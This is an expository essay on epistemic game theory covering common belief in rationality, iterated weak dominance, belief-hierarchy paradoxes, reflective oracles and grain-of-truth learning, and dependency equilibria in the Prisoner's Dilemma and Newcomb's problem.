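| **Ann: middle** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: down** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose Bob considers only one type of Ann, who expects left. Her only rational choice is up, so Bob's first hypothesis is that she plays up. Left and right give him the same payoff against up, so his second hypothesis breaks the tie. Middle and down are both irrational for this Ann, so Bob can make middle his second hypothesis, and he then picks left. Each player gets 2. Each assumes that the other is rational, that the other assumes this too, and so on.

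Now suppose Bob's ranking includes an Ann with every possible cautious ranking. Down is rational for some of these Anns, those who expect right, but middle is rational for none of them, because up always gives a higher payoff. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must therefore rank down above middle, so he picks right. If Ann assumes that he reasons this way, she picks down and gets 3, while he gets 1.

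Brandenburger and colleagues call a model *complete* if it includes all such versions of each player, and at least one version who is not cautious. The last requirement makes sense because someone who thinks everything is possible should also allow that others do not. Their positive result is that in a complete model, rational players who assume each other's rationality up to order m can choose exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of removing weakly dominated strategies. In the table, the first round removes middle, the second removes left and the third removes up, so assuming rationality up to order two is enough to leave only down and right. In any finite game, some finite order is enough to reach the strategies that survive every round.

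Their impossibility result concerns players who assume each other's rationality to every order. Ann must rank the irrational versions of Bob at the bottom. Above them go the versions who are rational but do not assume that she is. Next come those who assume that she is rational but do not assume that she assumes the same of them, and so on. In a complete model there are always further versions to separate, but her ranking is a finite list with a first hypothesis at the top. She runs out of places. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that no player can satisfy all the orders if the model is complete and also continuous, which means that similar rankings belong to similar versions of a player. The only requirement on the game is that at least one player's own choice sometimes affects her payoff. (This limit comes from the length of the ranking, and is separate from the paradox that arises when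 players have beliefs about each other's assumptions.)

Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, took the result as a sign that repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies requires players to know something about each other beforehand, which makes it more demanding than repeatedly removing strictly dominated ones. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, have since shown that the result depends on continuity. Without continuity, players in some complete models can assume each other's rationality to every order, and their choices are exactly those that survive the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. Keisler and Lee trace the difference to how much caution a player needs to assume something.

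Even where the theory works, ranked beliefs let a player assume something without assuming what follows from it. If Ann's first hypothesis is that Bob will make one choice, and her second gives equal odds to two others, she assumes that he will make the first choice. But she does not assume that he will make either the first or the second, because the second is no more likely than the third. The solution also relies on Bob explaining even the most unlikely choices as rational. If Ann is more likely to press the wrong button than to expect Bob to choose right, Bob has a good reason to rank middle above down.

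### Leaving some choices undecided

Cubitt and Sugden blame the contradictions on the requirement that common knowledge should sort every choice into one of two groups, those that a rational player might make and those that she will not. Building on Lewis's account of common knowledge, they write down the axioms and rules of inference that the players share, and ask what the players can deduce from them:

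1. At the start, the players have no conclusions about anyone.
2. They conclude that a choice is permissible if it is a best reply to every conjecture that fits their conclusions so far, and impermissible if it is a best reply to none.
3. A conjecture fits only if it gives every permissible choice some probability and every impermissible choice none.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they learn nothing new.

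A choice can be neither permissible nor impermissible. In the game with T and B, T is a best reply to every conjecture, so it is permissible. B is a best reply only if Ann is certain of L, which the players have neither established nor excluded. Bob must give T some probability, but he doesn't know how much, so both L and R remain undecided. On the three-lane road, staying in lane is permissible for both drivers, and pulling out is undecided. At the hotel, eating in one's room is permissible, and eating in the restaurant is undecided.

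Caution still has some effect. If we change the first game so that Bob always gets 1, both L and R are permissible. Ann must then give R some probability, so B is impermissible, even though strict dominance would never remove it. An earlier procedure by Cubitt and Sugden also removes more strategies than repeated strict dominance does.

Cubitt and Sugden prove that this kind of reasoning never leads to a contradiction in any finite game, for any coherent standard of rationality that can be written as rules of the right form. But the players may learn very little from it. In the first game, Bob gets no advice, though most people would tell him to pick L. More axioms might help in some games, but not in the hotel example, where any addition that settled whether a guest may use the restaurant would make the players' shared reasoning inconsistent.

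### Less caution or less certainty

We can also deny that rationality requires caution. Ann may then be certain that Bob will pick L, and B is a best reply to that conjecture. Bernheim's definition of rationalizable strategies allows such conjectures. This removes the contradiction, but the theory no longer rules out any outcome. Ann may pick B because she is certain of L, Bob may pick R because he is certain of B, and all four outcomes are consistent with common belief in rationality. The theory also lets Ann pick B even though T does just as well against L and better against R.

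Treating caution instead as a habit that some players have doesn't remove the contradiction if the habit is common knowledge, because Bob can still take step 2. To escape it, the players must be less certain about each other. Samuelson left open whether to give up caution or common knowledge, but leaned towards reconsidering common knowledge, since many arguments that rely on it are counterintuitive.

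In *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, Borgers (1994) showed that when it is only approximately common knowledge that players are cautious and maximise expected utility, weakly dominated choices are eliminated once, and then strictly dominated choices are eliminated repeatedly. Ben-Porath found the same procedure for games with successive moves, and Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had proposed it in 1990 for players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Dekel and Gul consider it the closest one can get to repeated elimination of weakly dominated choices from caution and near-certainty, and call the idea that these two assumptions yield the fully repeated version "flawed".

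In the first game, suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will make the wrong choice. On average, Ann earns 1 from T and 0.99 from B, while Bob earns 0.99 from L and 0.01 from R. So they pick T and L, and neither has a reason to reconsider, because each still sees a 1% chance of a wrong choice. With the same caution, both drivers stay in lane, and all three guests eat in their rooms.

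The procedure is weaker in the game with up, middle and down, where it removes middle and then stops because left and right still tie against up. Bob may be almost certain that Ann will play up, but his choice depends on whether he thinks middle or down is the more likely alternative, and he can't work that out from being nearly certain that she is rational.

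## Can two reasoners each work out what the other will do?

Common belief in rationality has infinitely many levels, and a player's conjecture may depend on any of them. It isn't obvious that anyone could write down such an infinite list of beliefs without contradiction, or that Ann could ever finish reasoning about Bob while he reasons about her.

### Endless beliefs in a small table

Harsanyi met the problem in the 1960s, when he studied games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. What Ann does depends on what she thinks Bob's payoffs are, on what she thinks he believes about hers, and so on. He solved this in a three-part paper of 1967–68 by using types, the labels that Aumann and Brandenburger later gave their Hi-Lo players.

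The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example with one type of Ann and two types of Bob. Ann picks up or down, and Bob picks left or right. Each gets 3 for up with left, 1 for down with right, and nothing otherwise. Bob 1 is certain that Ann will pick up, while Bob 2 gives up a probability of 0.2 and down 0.8. Ann's beliefs fit in four cells:

| Ann's probabilities | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
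|---|---|---|
| **He is Bob 1** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **He is Bob 2** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

We can read every order of belief from these numbers:

- *First order.* Ann gives left a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Up earns her 2.7 on average and down earns her 0.1, so she should pick up.
- *Second order.* Ann thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Bob picks left and is certain of up, a 0.4 chance that he picks left while thinking up only 20% likely, and a 0.1 chance that he picks right with that same conjecture. Both types of Bob are certain that Ann gives left a probability of 0.9, since there is only one type of Ann.
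- *Higher orders.* Ann is certain that Bob is certain that she gives left a probability of 0.9, and so on without end.

Ann's second-order belief has to pair Bob's choices with his conjectures to show whether she thinks he is rational. Bob 2 earns 0.8 on average from right and 0.6 from left, so left is a mistake for him, and Ann believes Bob is irrational with probability 0.4. If she moved the 0.1 for right from Bob 2 to Bob 1 but kept the total probabilities for each choice and each Bob the same, the probability that he is irrational would be 0.6.

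A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree. For example, the second-order probabilities for left must add up to the first-order 0.9. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a single model of types contains every coherent hierarchy, provided that each player also believes the others' hierarchies are coherent, believes that the others believe this, and so on. Theorists can therefore use types without excluding any such hierarchy.

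The result depends on probabilities. According to the encyclopedia, no such universal model exists if we describe only what players know and consider possible. Ann can consider it possible, for every number k, that mutual knowledge of some fact reaches order k, and still not consider it possible that the fact is common knowledge. But if, for every k, she gives a probability of at least 0.3 to mutual belief reaching order k, she must give at least 0.3 to common belief.

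### A belief that no model can include

Beyond a list of hierarchies, we could want a model in which, for any view of Bob that we can describe, some type of Ann holds exactly that view. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in 2006 that no such model exists.

Their paradox is about a player's *assumption*, which here means his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. (The word had a different meaning for ranked beliefs.) In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), Bob believes a claim about Ann if it holds in every state of hers that he considers possible. He assumes it if it holds in those states and no others. If he considers only her states 1 and 2 possible, he believes that she is in state 1, 2 or 3, but he assumes that she is in state 1 or 2.

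Consider the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." If C is the claim that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then the sentence means that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is C.

- Suppose C is true. Ann then believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She is aware of her own beliefs, so she also believes C. But she thinks that C is Bob's assumption, so she believes that his assumption is right. If her beliefs are consistent, she can't believe both, so C is false.
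- Suppose C is false. Ann is aware of this too, so she believes that C is false. Since she thinks that C is Bob's assumption, she believes that his assumption is wrong. But then C is true.

So nobody with consistent beliefs can be in the state the sentence describes, although the sentence is grammatical. Brandenburger and Keisler turned this into a theorem that no model is *assumption-complete* for all the claims definable in its own first-order language. A model is assumption-complete for a family of claims if, for every claim in the family about one player, some type of the other player assumes it. Claims in the first-order language describe which types consider which others possible, using words like "and", "not", "every" and "some".

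The formal argument is short. Suppose that there were such a model:

1. Call a type of Ann *overlooked* if every type of Bob that she considers possible considers her impossible.
2. Some type of Bob must then consider possible exactly the overlooked Anns. Call any such type a *spotter*.
3. Some type of Ann must consider possible exactly the spotters.
4. If she is overlooked, the spotters consider her possible, because they consider every overlooked Ann possible. So she is not overlooked.
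5. If she is not overlooked, some spotter considers her possible. But spotters consider only overlooked Anns possible, so she is overlooked.

This version doesn't assume that Ann is aware of her own beliefs. It resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) contrasts this version with the sentence as stated in words, which is closer to the liar paradox because it refers to being wrong. The paper treats the puzzle as an example of something nobody can believe, and extends it to more than two players. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) presents a related paradox without self-reference.

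A model can still be complete for a narrower family of claims, and the encyclopedia cites one that Thomas Mariotti, Martin Meier and Michele Piccione built in 2005. The family cannot include every collection of types, because there are always more collections than types. If Bob has three types, they form eight collections, so Ann needs at least eight types. But then her types form at least 256 collections, and Bob has only three types to assume them. The theorem therefore rules out a model in which the players take nothing for granted about each other, but it does little harm to someone analysing a particular game, who can list the beliefs that matter.

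### Players that run each other's programs

Players with consistent beliefs still have to work out their predictions. In 1987 Binmore imagined players that are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited time and memory, and that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. Each machine could predict the other by running its program. But if both do this, A runs B's program, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither makes a move. Binmore concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) builds on his example.

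How serious this is depends on the game. In Hi-Lo, the machines could agree to stop after a fixed number of levels and assume that the player at the bottom picks high. Every player above then picks high too, and all the predictions are right. Extra levels only add running time, though it can grow quickly. If the players may randomise, each program has to run the other many times to estimate a probability, and with 100 runs per level, five levels take ten billion runs.

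In matching pennies, stopping early doesn't help, because the predictions cycle as they do for Holmes and Moriarty. Either player wins by looking exactly one level further than the other, so they can't both predict each other correctly. This holds for any method of prediction, as long as each machine's program fully determines its move.

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a stronger machine doesn't help either. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, and a halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A player with a halting oracle could predict every ordinary program. But if both players have one, neither is an ordinary program, so the oracles don't guarantee that either player can predict the other.

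### Learning from repeated play

Instead of deducing Bob's strategy, Ann might learn it by playing against him many times. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied a game that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies that the others might use throughout, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always chooses a best reply. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the strategies that the others actually use, the players' forecasts become accurate with probability one. Their play also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

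A tiny probability is enough because wrong hypotheses quickly lose probability when they predict badly. Suppose Bob follows a fixed rule without randomising, and Ann gives that rule a probability of 1/1,000. She must give at least 1/1,000 to the whole sequence of moves he will actually make. Each time she gives his next move a probability below one half, the probability she has given to his moves so far falls by more than half. Ten halvings would bring it below 1/1,000, so this can happen at most nine times.

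The condition is much harder to satisfy for both players at once. Ann must give some probability to Bob's actual strategy, which is a best reply to his beliefs about her, and Bob must do the same for Ann's. So the players need a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player will use.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small set of strategies contains a best reply to any belief that the other player is using one of them. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set either cooperates until some round and defects from then on, or plans to cooperate forever. All of them defect permanently once the other player has defected. If Ann is certain that Bob is using one of these strategies, she expects him to defect forever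 after any defection, so she should do the same. Before that, she only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, so her best reply is also in the set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the set stops working if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Bob might now forgive a defection, so Ann's best plan may be a more complicated one outside the set, such as cooperating again after a defection to find out whether he will. Best replies tend to be more complicated than the strategies they respond to.

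### Rational players who never learn

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that in many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough and each player chooses a best reply to those beliefs, each ends up with a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar calls this kind of diversity neutrality. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) shows that for a large class of games, no beliefs can at once satisfy a diversity condition, make the opponent's strategy learnable, and allow for the players' own best replies.

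*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks that the other is tossing the same weighted coin every round and tries to learn its weight. If A began by treating all weights as equally likely and has seen B play six heads in ten rounds, A now expects heads with probability 7/12. A wants to match, so A plays heads for certain. Unless heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs, A always has one best side, so A's rule switches between certain heads and certain tails. B follows the same kind of rule, which both players ruled out by assuming that the other was tossing a weighted coin. With simple forecasting rules like this one, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still approach those of the Nash equilibrium, so an outside observer might see a regular pattern.

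Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies to Nachbar that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies in the set, not every strategy. He shows that they can do this in a class of games that includes coordination games, where a player loses nothing by being predictable.

Foster and Young prove a result that holds whatever the players believe at the start. Their game is matching pennies with uncertain tastes. The loser buys the winner a treat, perhaps an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. In the formal version, each payoff is 1 or −1 plus a small random amount. These amounts are drawn once from a continuous range before play starts, and each player sees only their own.

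Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast and the opponent's true probabilities shrinks to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed. If the random amounts added to the payoffs are small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for perfectly rational players using any learning rule based on observed moves, however much they care about future rounds, as long as they care less about later ones.

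The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round:

1. If both predict well, they can't both be choosing a side for certain, because the one who was about to lose would foresee it and switch. So at least one of them is randomising.
2. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both sides are worth exactly the same. Suppose A expects heads with probability 0.49, and losing is worth 0 either way. A win on heads must then be worth exactly 51/49 times as much to A as a win on tails.
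3. By any given round, only finitely many sequences of moves are possible, so A can have only finitely many forecasts. Each requires an exact ratio between A's payoffs, and the chance that A's randomly drawn payoffs have one of these ratios is zero.

Foster and Young prove that if two players who plan ahead could predict each other well, both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which is possible for almost no payoffs.

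The argument depends on the word "exactly". If A were willing to give up a tiny amount, A could toss a fair coin every round, and B could predict the probabilities. The argument also depends on the payoffs staying the same. If they shifted every round with the players' hidden moods, as in Harsanyi's account of mixed equilibria, a player could choose a side each round without randomizing and still seem random to everyone else.

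### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues designed a *reflective* oracle that lets ideal reasoners predict each other. A program can query it about whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number p, even if that program uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If they are equal, it may answer at random.

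That last permission avoids the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then output 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle answered yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the only correct answer would be no. If the oracle answered yes less than half the time, the only correct answer would be yes. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable.

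A player can use the oracle to choose between two acts without simulating anyone. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u₁ and u₀ be the payoffs of act 1 and act 0, given how the other players act. The player writes a small program that outputs 1 with an average probability of (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2, which is above one half exactly when act 1 has the higher average payoff. The player then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. The other players may be asking the oracle about this player at the same time.

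In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make each player show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. In Hi-Lo, one oracle therefore leads both players to choose high, and another leads both to choose low. An oracle ends the regress because its answers are already consistent with each other. When several consistent sets of answers exist, each oracle specifies one of them.

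Leike and colleagues used these oracles to construct a set of strategies that meets the needs of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. It contains every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, and also the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. Best replies now stay in the set because a program with the same oracle can work them out. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the earlier paper had not fully proved the case of repeated games with known payoffs, and they supply the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Players who reason by Bayes' rule over this set converge to an approximate equilibrium, even if they don't know that the others also use Bayes' rule.

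This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Nachbar's theorem requires every randomising strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart in the set, which chooses only moves that the randomising strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's randomness produces strategies that have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, but the set covers only payoffs that a program can compute. The oracle can also adjust the players' forecasts until both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same, a coincidence that Foster and Young showed to be infinitely unlikely.

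A grain of truth is not enough for players to converge if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. A repeats heads, heads, tails, while B always plays heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins one third. Either could do better by changing strategy, but neither tries, because each started out nearly certain that leaving the routine would mean never being rewarded again. The players do converge if they use Thompson sampling, which makes them explore by having each player pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again.

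*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. These agents start by giving more probability to simpler worlds, and worlds that contain similar agents are simpler to describe. Each agent therefore expects similar agents to act alike, so its own choice can be evidence about theirs. When their beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each acts optimally given its beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

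### What more computing power could change

More time and memory would let Hi-Lo players reason through more levels. More time and memory would not help deterministic players predict each other at matching pennies, or produce a model that is assumption-complete for every definable claim, because both goals are contradictory. Foster and Young's players have enough computing power, but they don't know each other's payoffs, and their exact rationality prevents them from randomising.

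Reflective oracles fall between these cases. No program can compute such an oracle's answers in a finite time, but Leike and colleagues prove that, for some reflective oracles, a program can produce guesses that get closer and closer to the answers. Nobody can tell at any point how close the guesses are. Players could therefore approximate this kind of prediction in principle, but with no guarantee of when it would become reliable.

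The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. In Hi-Lo, if Ann consults an oracle that would lead both players to choose high if they shared it, and Bob consults one that would lead both to choose low, then Ann chooses high, Bob chooses low, and both get nothing, even though each oracle's answers are consistent.

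## When a player's own choice is evidence of the other's

Nearly every calculation so far has used the same probabilities for Bob's choices whatever Ann does. Expected utility theory does not require this assumption, and the choice it recommends in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on it.

The game takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing on him.

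| | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability p, whatever she does. Cooperating earns her 3p on average, and defecting earns her 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

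Now suppose Ann thinks that Bob will match her choice, whichever it is, with probability q. Cooperating earns her 3q on average. Defecting earns her 1 if he matches her and 4 if he doesn't, which averages 4 − 3q. Cooperating is therefore better when q exceeds 2/3.

Matching is a special case. In general, Ann has one probability that Bob cooperates if she does, and another that he cooperates if she defects. Her expected payoff is three times the first probability if she cooperates, and 1 plus three times the second if she defects. So cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1/3. The standard assumption is that the two are equal. The dispute is about what could justify a difference, and whether it should count if Ann's choice has no influence on Bob's.

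### The mirror argument

One well-known case for cooperating appeals only to the players' rationality and the symmetry of the game:

1. Ann and Bob are both rational.
2. The game looks the same from either side, so they face the same problem.
3. Rational people who face the same problem reason alike, and so choose alike.
4. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
5. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
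6. So Ann should cooperate.

The philosopher Lawrence Davis made this argument in 1977, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous in his *Scientific American* column. Hofstadter (1985) called people who cooperate on such grounds "superrational". They must recognise that the dilemma is symmetric and that the other players are as able as they are. Fourny (2017) recounts that when Hofstadter put a 20-player version to his colleagues, the writer Martin Gardner compared it to a puzzle about prediction called Newcomb's problem and defected with some regret.

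The third premise does not hold in every game. The two drivers on the three-lane road faced the same problem, but caution and common knowledge of rationality gave them different roles. In the Dilemma, standard theory does recommend the same choice to both players, but that choice is to defect. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, agrees that cooperating can be rational but argues that the mirror argument doesn't establish this. Mutual defection satisfies the fourth step just as well, and the argument includes no theory of rationality from which cooperation would follow. The argument is also hard to apply to asymmetric games.

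The move from the fourth step to the last also requires a further assumption. The third premise is only about what rational people do. If defecting is the rational choice, Ann would be making a mistake by cooperating, and the premise doesn't imply that Bob would make the same one. A similar problem arose in the centipede game, where theorists kept assuming that Bob believed Ann was rational while asking what he would do if she acted irrationally. To conclude that Bob would cooperate if she did, Ann has to think that their choices would match even if their reasoning went wrong. That is plausible for two copies of one program, but less so for two strangers who have only their intelligence in common.

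### Newcomb's problem and the causal reply

Critics of the argument reply that Ann can't change what Bob does. If he is going to cooperate, she gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he is going to defect, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A high q means only that her choice is a good sign of his. Similarly, people who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who don't, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain.

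Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, isolates this disagreement. You may take a closed box alone, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both boxes, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open one adds $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Its followers are called one-boxers. In a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one.

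The Dilemma is a Newcomb problem with two players, in which Bob's choice serves as the prediction, but its payoffs make it less extreme. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential calculation favours taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, whereas in the Dilemma it favours cooperating only if Bob matches Ann's choice more than two thirds of the time.

If Ann is an evidential reasoner, she can accept that she has no influence on Bob. She wants to know how well she should expect to do if she cooperates and how well if she defects. Using the same probability of Bob cooperating in both cases would ignore her belief that her choice is evidence of his. Evidential reasoners who expect to match each other get 3 each, while causal reasoners get 1. Causal theorists answer that the evidential reasoners were lucky in their partners, and that each would have got 4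 by defecting. The two sides can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether an act is rational because of what it would bring about or because of what the agent should expect on learning that she has done it.

### May Ann predict her own choice?

A natural way to describe a dependence between the players is to give a probability to each combination of choices, such as 1/3 to both cooperating. This also gives a probability to Ann's own choice, and it is not obvious that she can assign a probability to her choice while she is still deciding.

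The philosopher Isaac Levi, who discussed Kadane and Larkey's views in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, held that a player can't assign probabilities to her own options while choosing among them. Roughly, he argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. Suppose Ann is certain that she will choose rationally and works out that defecting is rational. She must then give cooperating a probability of zero. But if she is certain that she won't cooperate, cooperating is no longer one of her options, and the advice to pick the best one becomes empty. Bets can't measure her probabilities either. If someone offers her a bet that she will cooperate, she can win it by cooperating, so her answer shows what she intends to do, not how likely she thinks it is.

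Aumann's models, by contrast, including the one behind his theorem on correlated equilibrium, treat the players' own choices as uncertain. In a later paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus report that Aumann answered a worry of this kind by saying that the model describes an outside observer's point of view. Such an observer can be as uncertain about Ann's choice as about Bob's.

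Read this way, Aumann's models are compatible with Levi's denial, which applies only to the person deliberating. But they don't support cooperation in the Dilemma. In a correlated equilibrium, Ann can't do better by switching actions while the probabilities she assigns to Bob's actions stay the same, and likewise for Bob. In the Dilemma, each player always does better by switching from cooperating to defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

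Levi's denial doesn't rule out the calculation with q either, because that calculation uses only the probability of Bob's choice given each of Ann's, not the probability that Ann will cooperate. Spohn points out that under the general rule the decision theorist Peter Fishburn set out in 1964, everything except perhaps the acts themselves has a probability given each possible act. If Levi is right, though, Ann can't calculate these conditional probabilities from joint probabilities that include her own choice. She has to get them from another source, such as records of how similar pairs have chosen.

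Such evidence can also disappear while she deliberates. Suppose the records show that choices match because the people in each pair had similar temperaments, and trusting people cooperate. If Ann already knows that she is trusting, she learns nothing more about Bob from her choice, and the gap between her two probabilities closes. She should then defect, even by the evidential calculation. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because an inner feeling she can notice, like a tickle, already contains all the evidence her act would provide. Her choice remains evidence only if it reveals something she can't learn by introspection, such as the conclusion of an argument she and Bob are both still working through.

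### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn uses these conditional probabilities to define an equilibrium concept, the dependency equilibrium. The players' beliefs assign a probability to every combination of choices. Any option with a positive probability must have at least as high an expected utility as every other option, where each option's expected utility is conditional on the player choosing it. Spohn had the idea 24 years before he published his 2007 paper, but put it aside at first because he doubted that it made sense.

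With the payoffs above, these probabilities form a dependency equilibrium:

| | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Ann: defect** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 2/3, and she averages 2. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/3, and she averages 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Neither player can do better by changing their choice. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because if Ann treated Bob's probability of cooperating as fixed at 2/3 and switched from cooperating to defecting, she would expect 3.

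There is a symmetric equilibrium of this kind for every probability x that each player cooperates. Each player's average payoff in it is 1 + 2x, which ranges from 1 when both are certain to defect to 3 when both are certain to cooperate. If Ann is certain to cooperate, calculating the probability of Bob's choice given that she defects involves dividing by zero. Spohn avoids this by starting with a small probability of defection and letting it shrink to zero. Suppose that almost all of this small probability falls on both players defecting together. Given that Ann defects, Bob then almost certainly defects too, so she expects about 1, compared with almost 3 if she cooperates. Cooperating remains better for her as the probability shrinks.

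Spohn proves more generally that any combination of choices that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So this theory allows mutual cooperation in the Dilemma, as well as mutual defection and many mixtures of the two. It rules out an outcome in which one player is certain to cooperate and the other is certain to defect, because each player must expect at least what they could guarantee themselves, which in the Dilemma is 1.

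Dependence can also hurt the players. In Hi-Lo, suppose each player is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do. Each then expects to earn nothing from either choice, so these beliefs also form a dependency equilibrium. To recommend mutual cooperation in the Dilemma, a theorist has to add a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as picking one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

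Critics call such reasoning magical thinking, because Ann seems to believe that her choice controls Bob's. Spohn and colleagues reply that this criticism confuses correlation with causation. Two events can be correlated without either causing the other if they have a common cause. Ann and Bob each choose based on their own beliefs and desires, which may have shaped each other's long before the game, for example if the two suspects had committed crimes together for years.

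A player can acquire such beliefs by keeping a record of both players' choices. Suppose Ann and Bob have played 100 times. Both cooperated 40 times, both defected 40 times, and each cooperated alone 10 times. If Ann counts only Bob's choices, she finds that he cooperated half the time, and she should defect. If she counts pairs of choices, she finds that he cooperated in 80% of the rounds in which she did and in 20% of the rounds in which she defected. Cooperating then earns her 2.4 on average, and defecting earns her 1.6. Spohn and colleagues ask why anyone would use the partial record when the full one is available.

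The common cause is a good answer to the charge of magical thinking because it shows that Ann's beliefs can be reasonable, but it is a weaker argument for acting on them. A causal theorist can accept that a common cause links the prediction and the choice in Newcomb's problem and still take both boxes. Spohn says that players are free to break the dependence, in which case they defect. But if Ann can break it while Bob maintains it, she gets 4. Spohn's defence relies on a further theory in which agents include their own states of mind in the problem they are solving. He thinks this theory can justify taking one box even from a causal point of view. Spohn and colleagues prefer not to choose between causal and evidential decision theory, but their equilibrium uses the evidential calculation, so anyone who rejects that calculation has little reason to accept the equilibrium as an account of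 rational choice.

### Players who can see through each other

Ann could also think that Bob might notice if she changed her mind. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, illustrate this with two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small gain, and being sued costs a lot, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If a firm thinks the other might learn of its plan and sue in return, it may prefer not to sue. A 1% chance of a leak is enough to deter a firm if being sued costs more than a hundred times what suing gains and the firm otherwise expects the other not to sue.

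Each player in these models is certain of her own strategy, so conditional probabilities can't be used to work out what would happen if she did something else. Halpern and Pass therefore use a closest-state rule like the one in Halpern's reply to Aumann's theorem on backward induction, except that the other players may now change their plans too. A player is rational if her strategy does at least as well as every alternative, given how she thinks the others would respond to the change.

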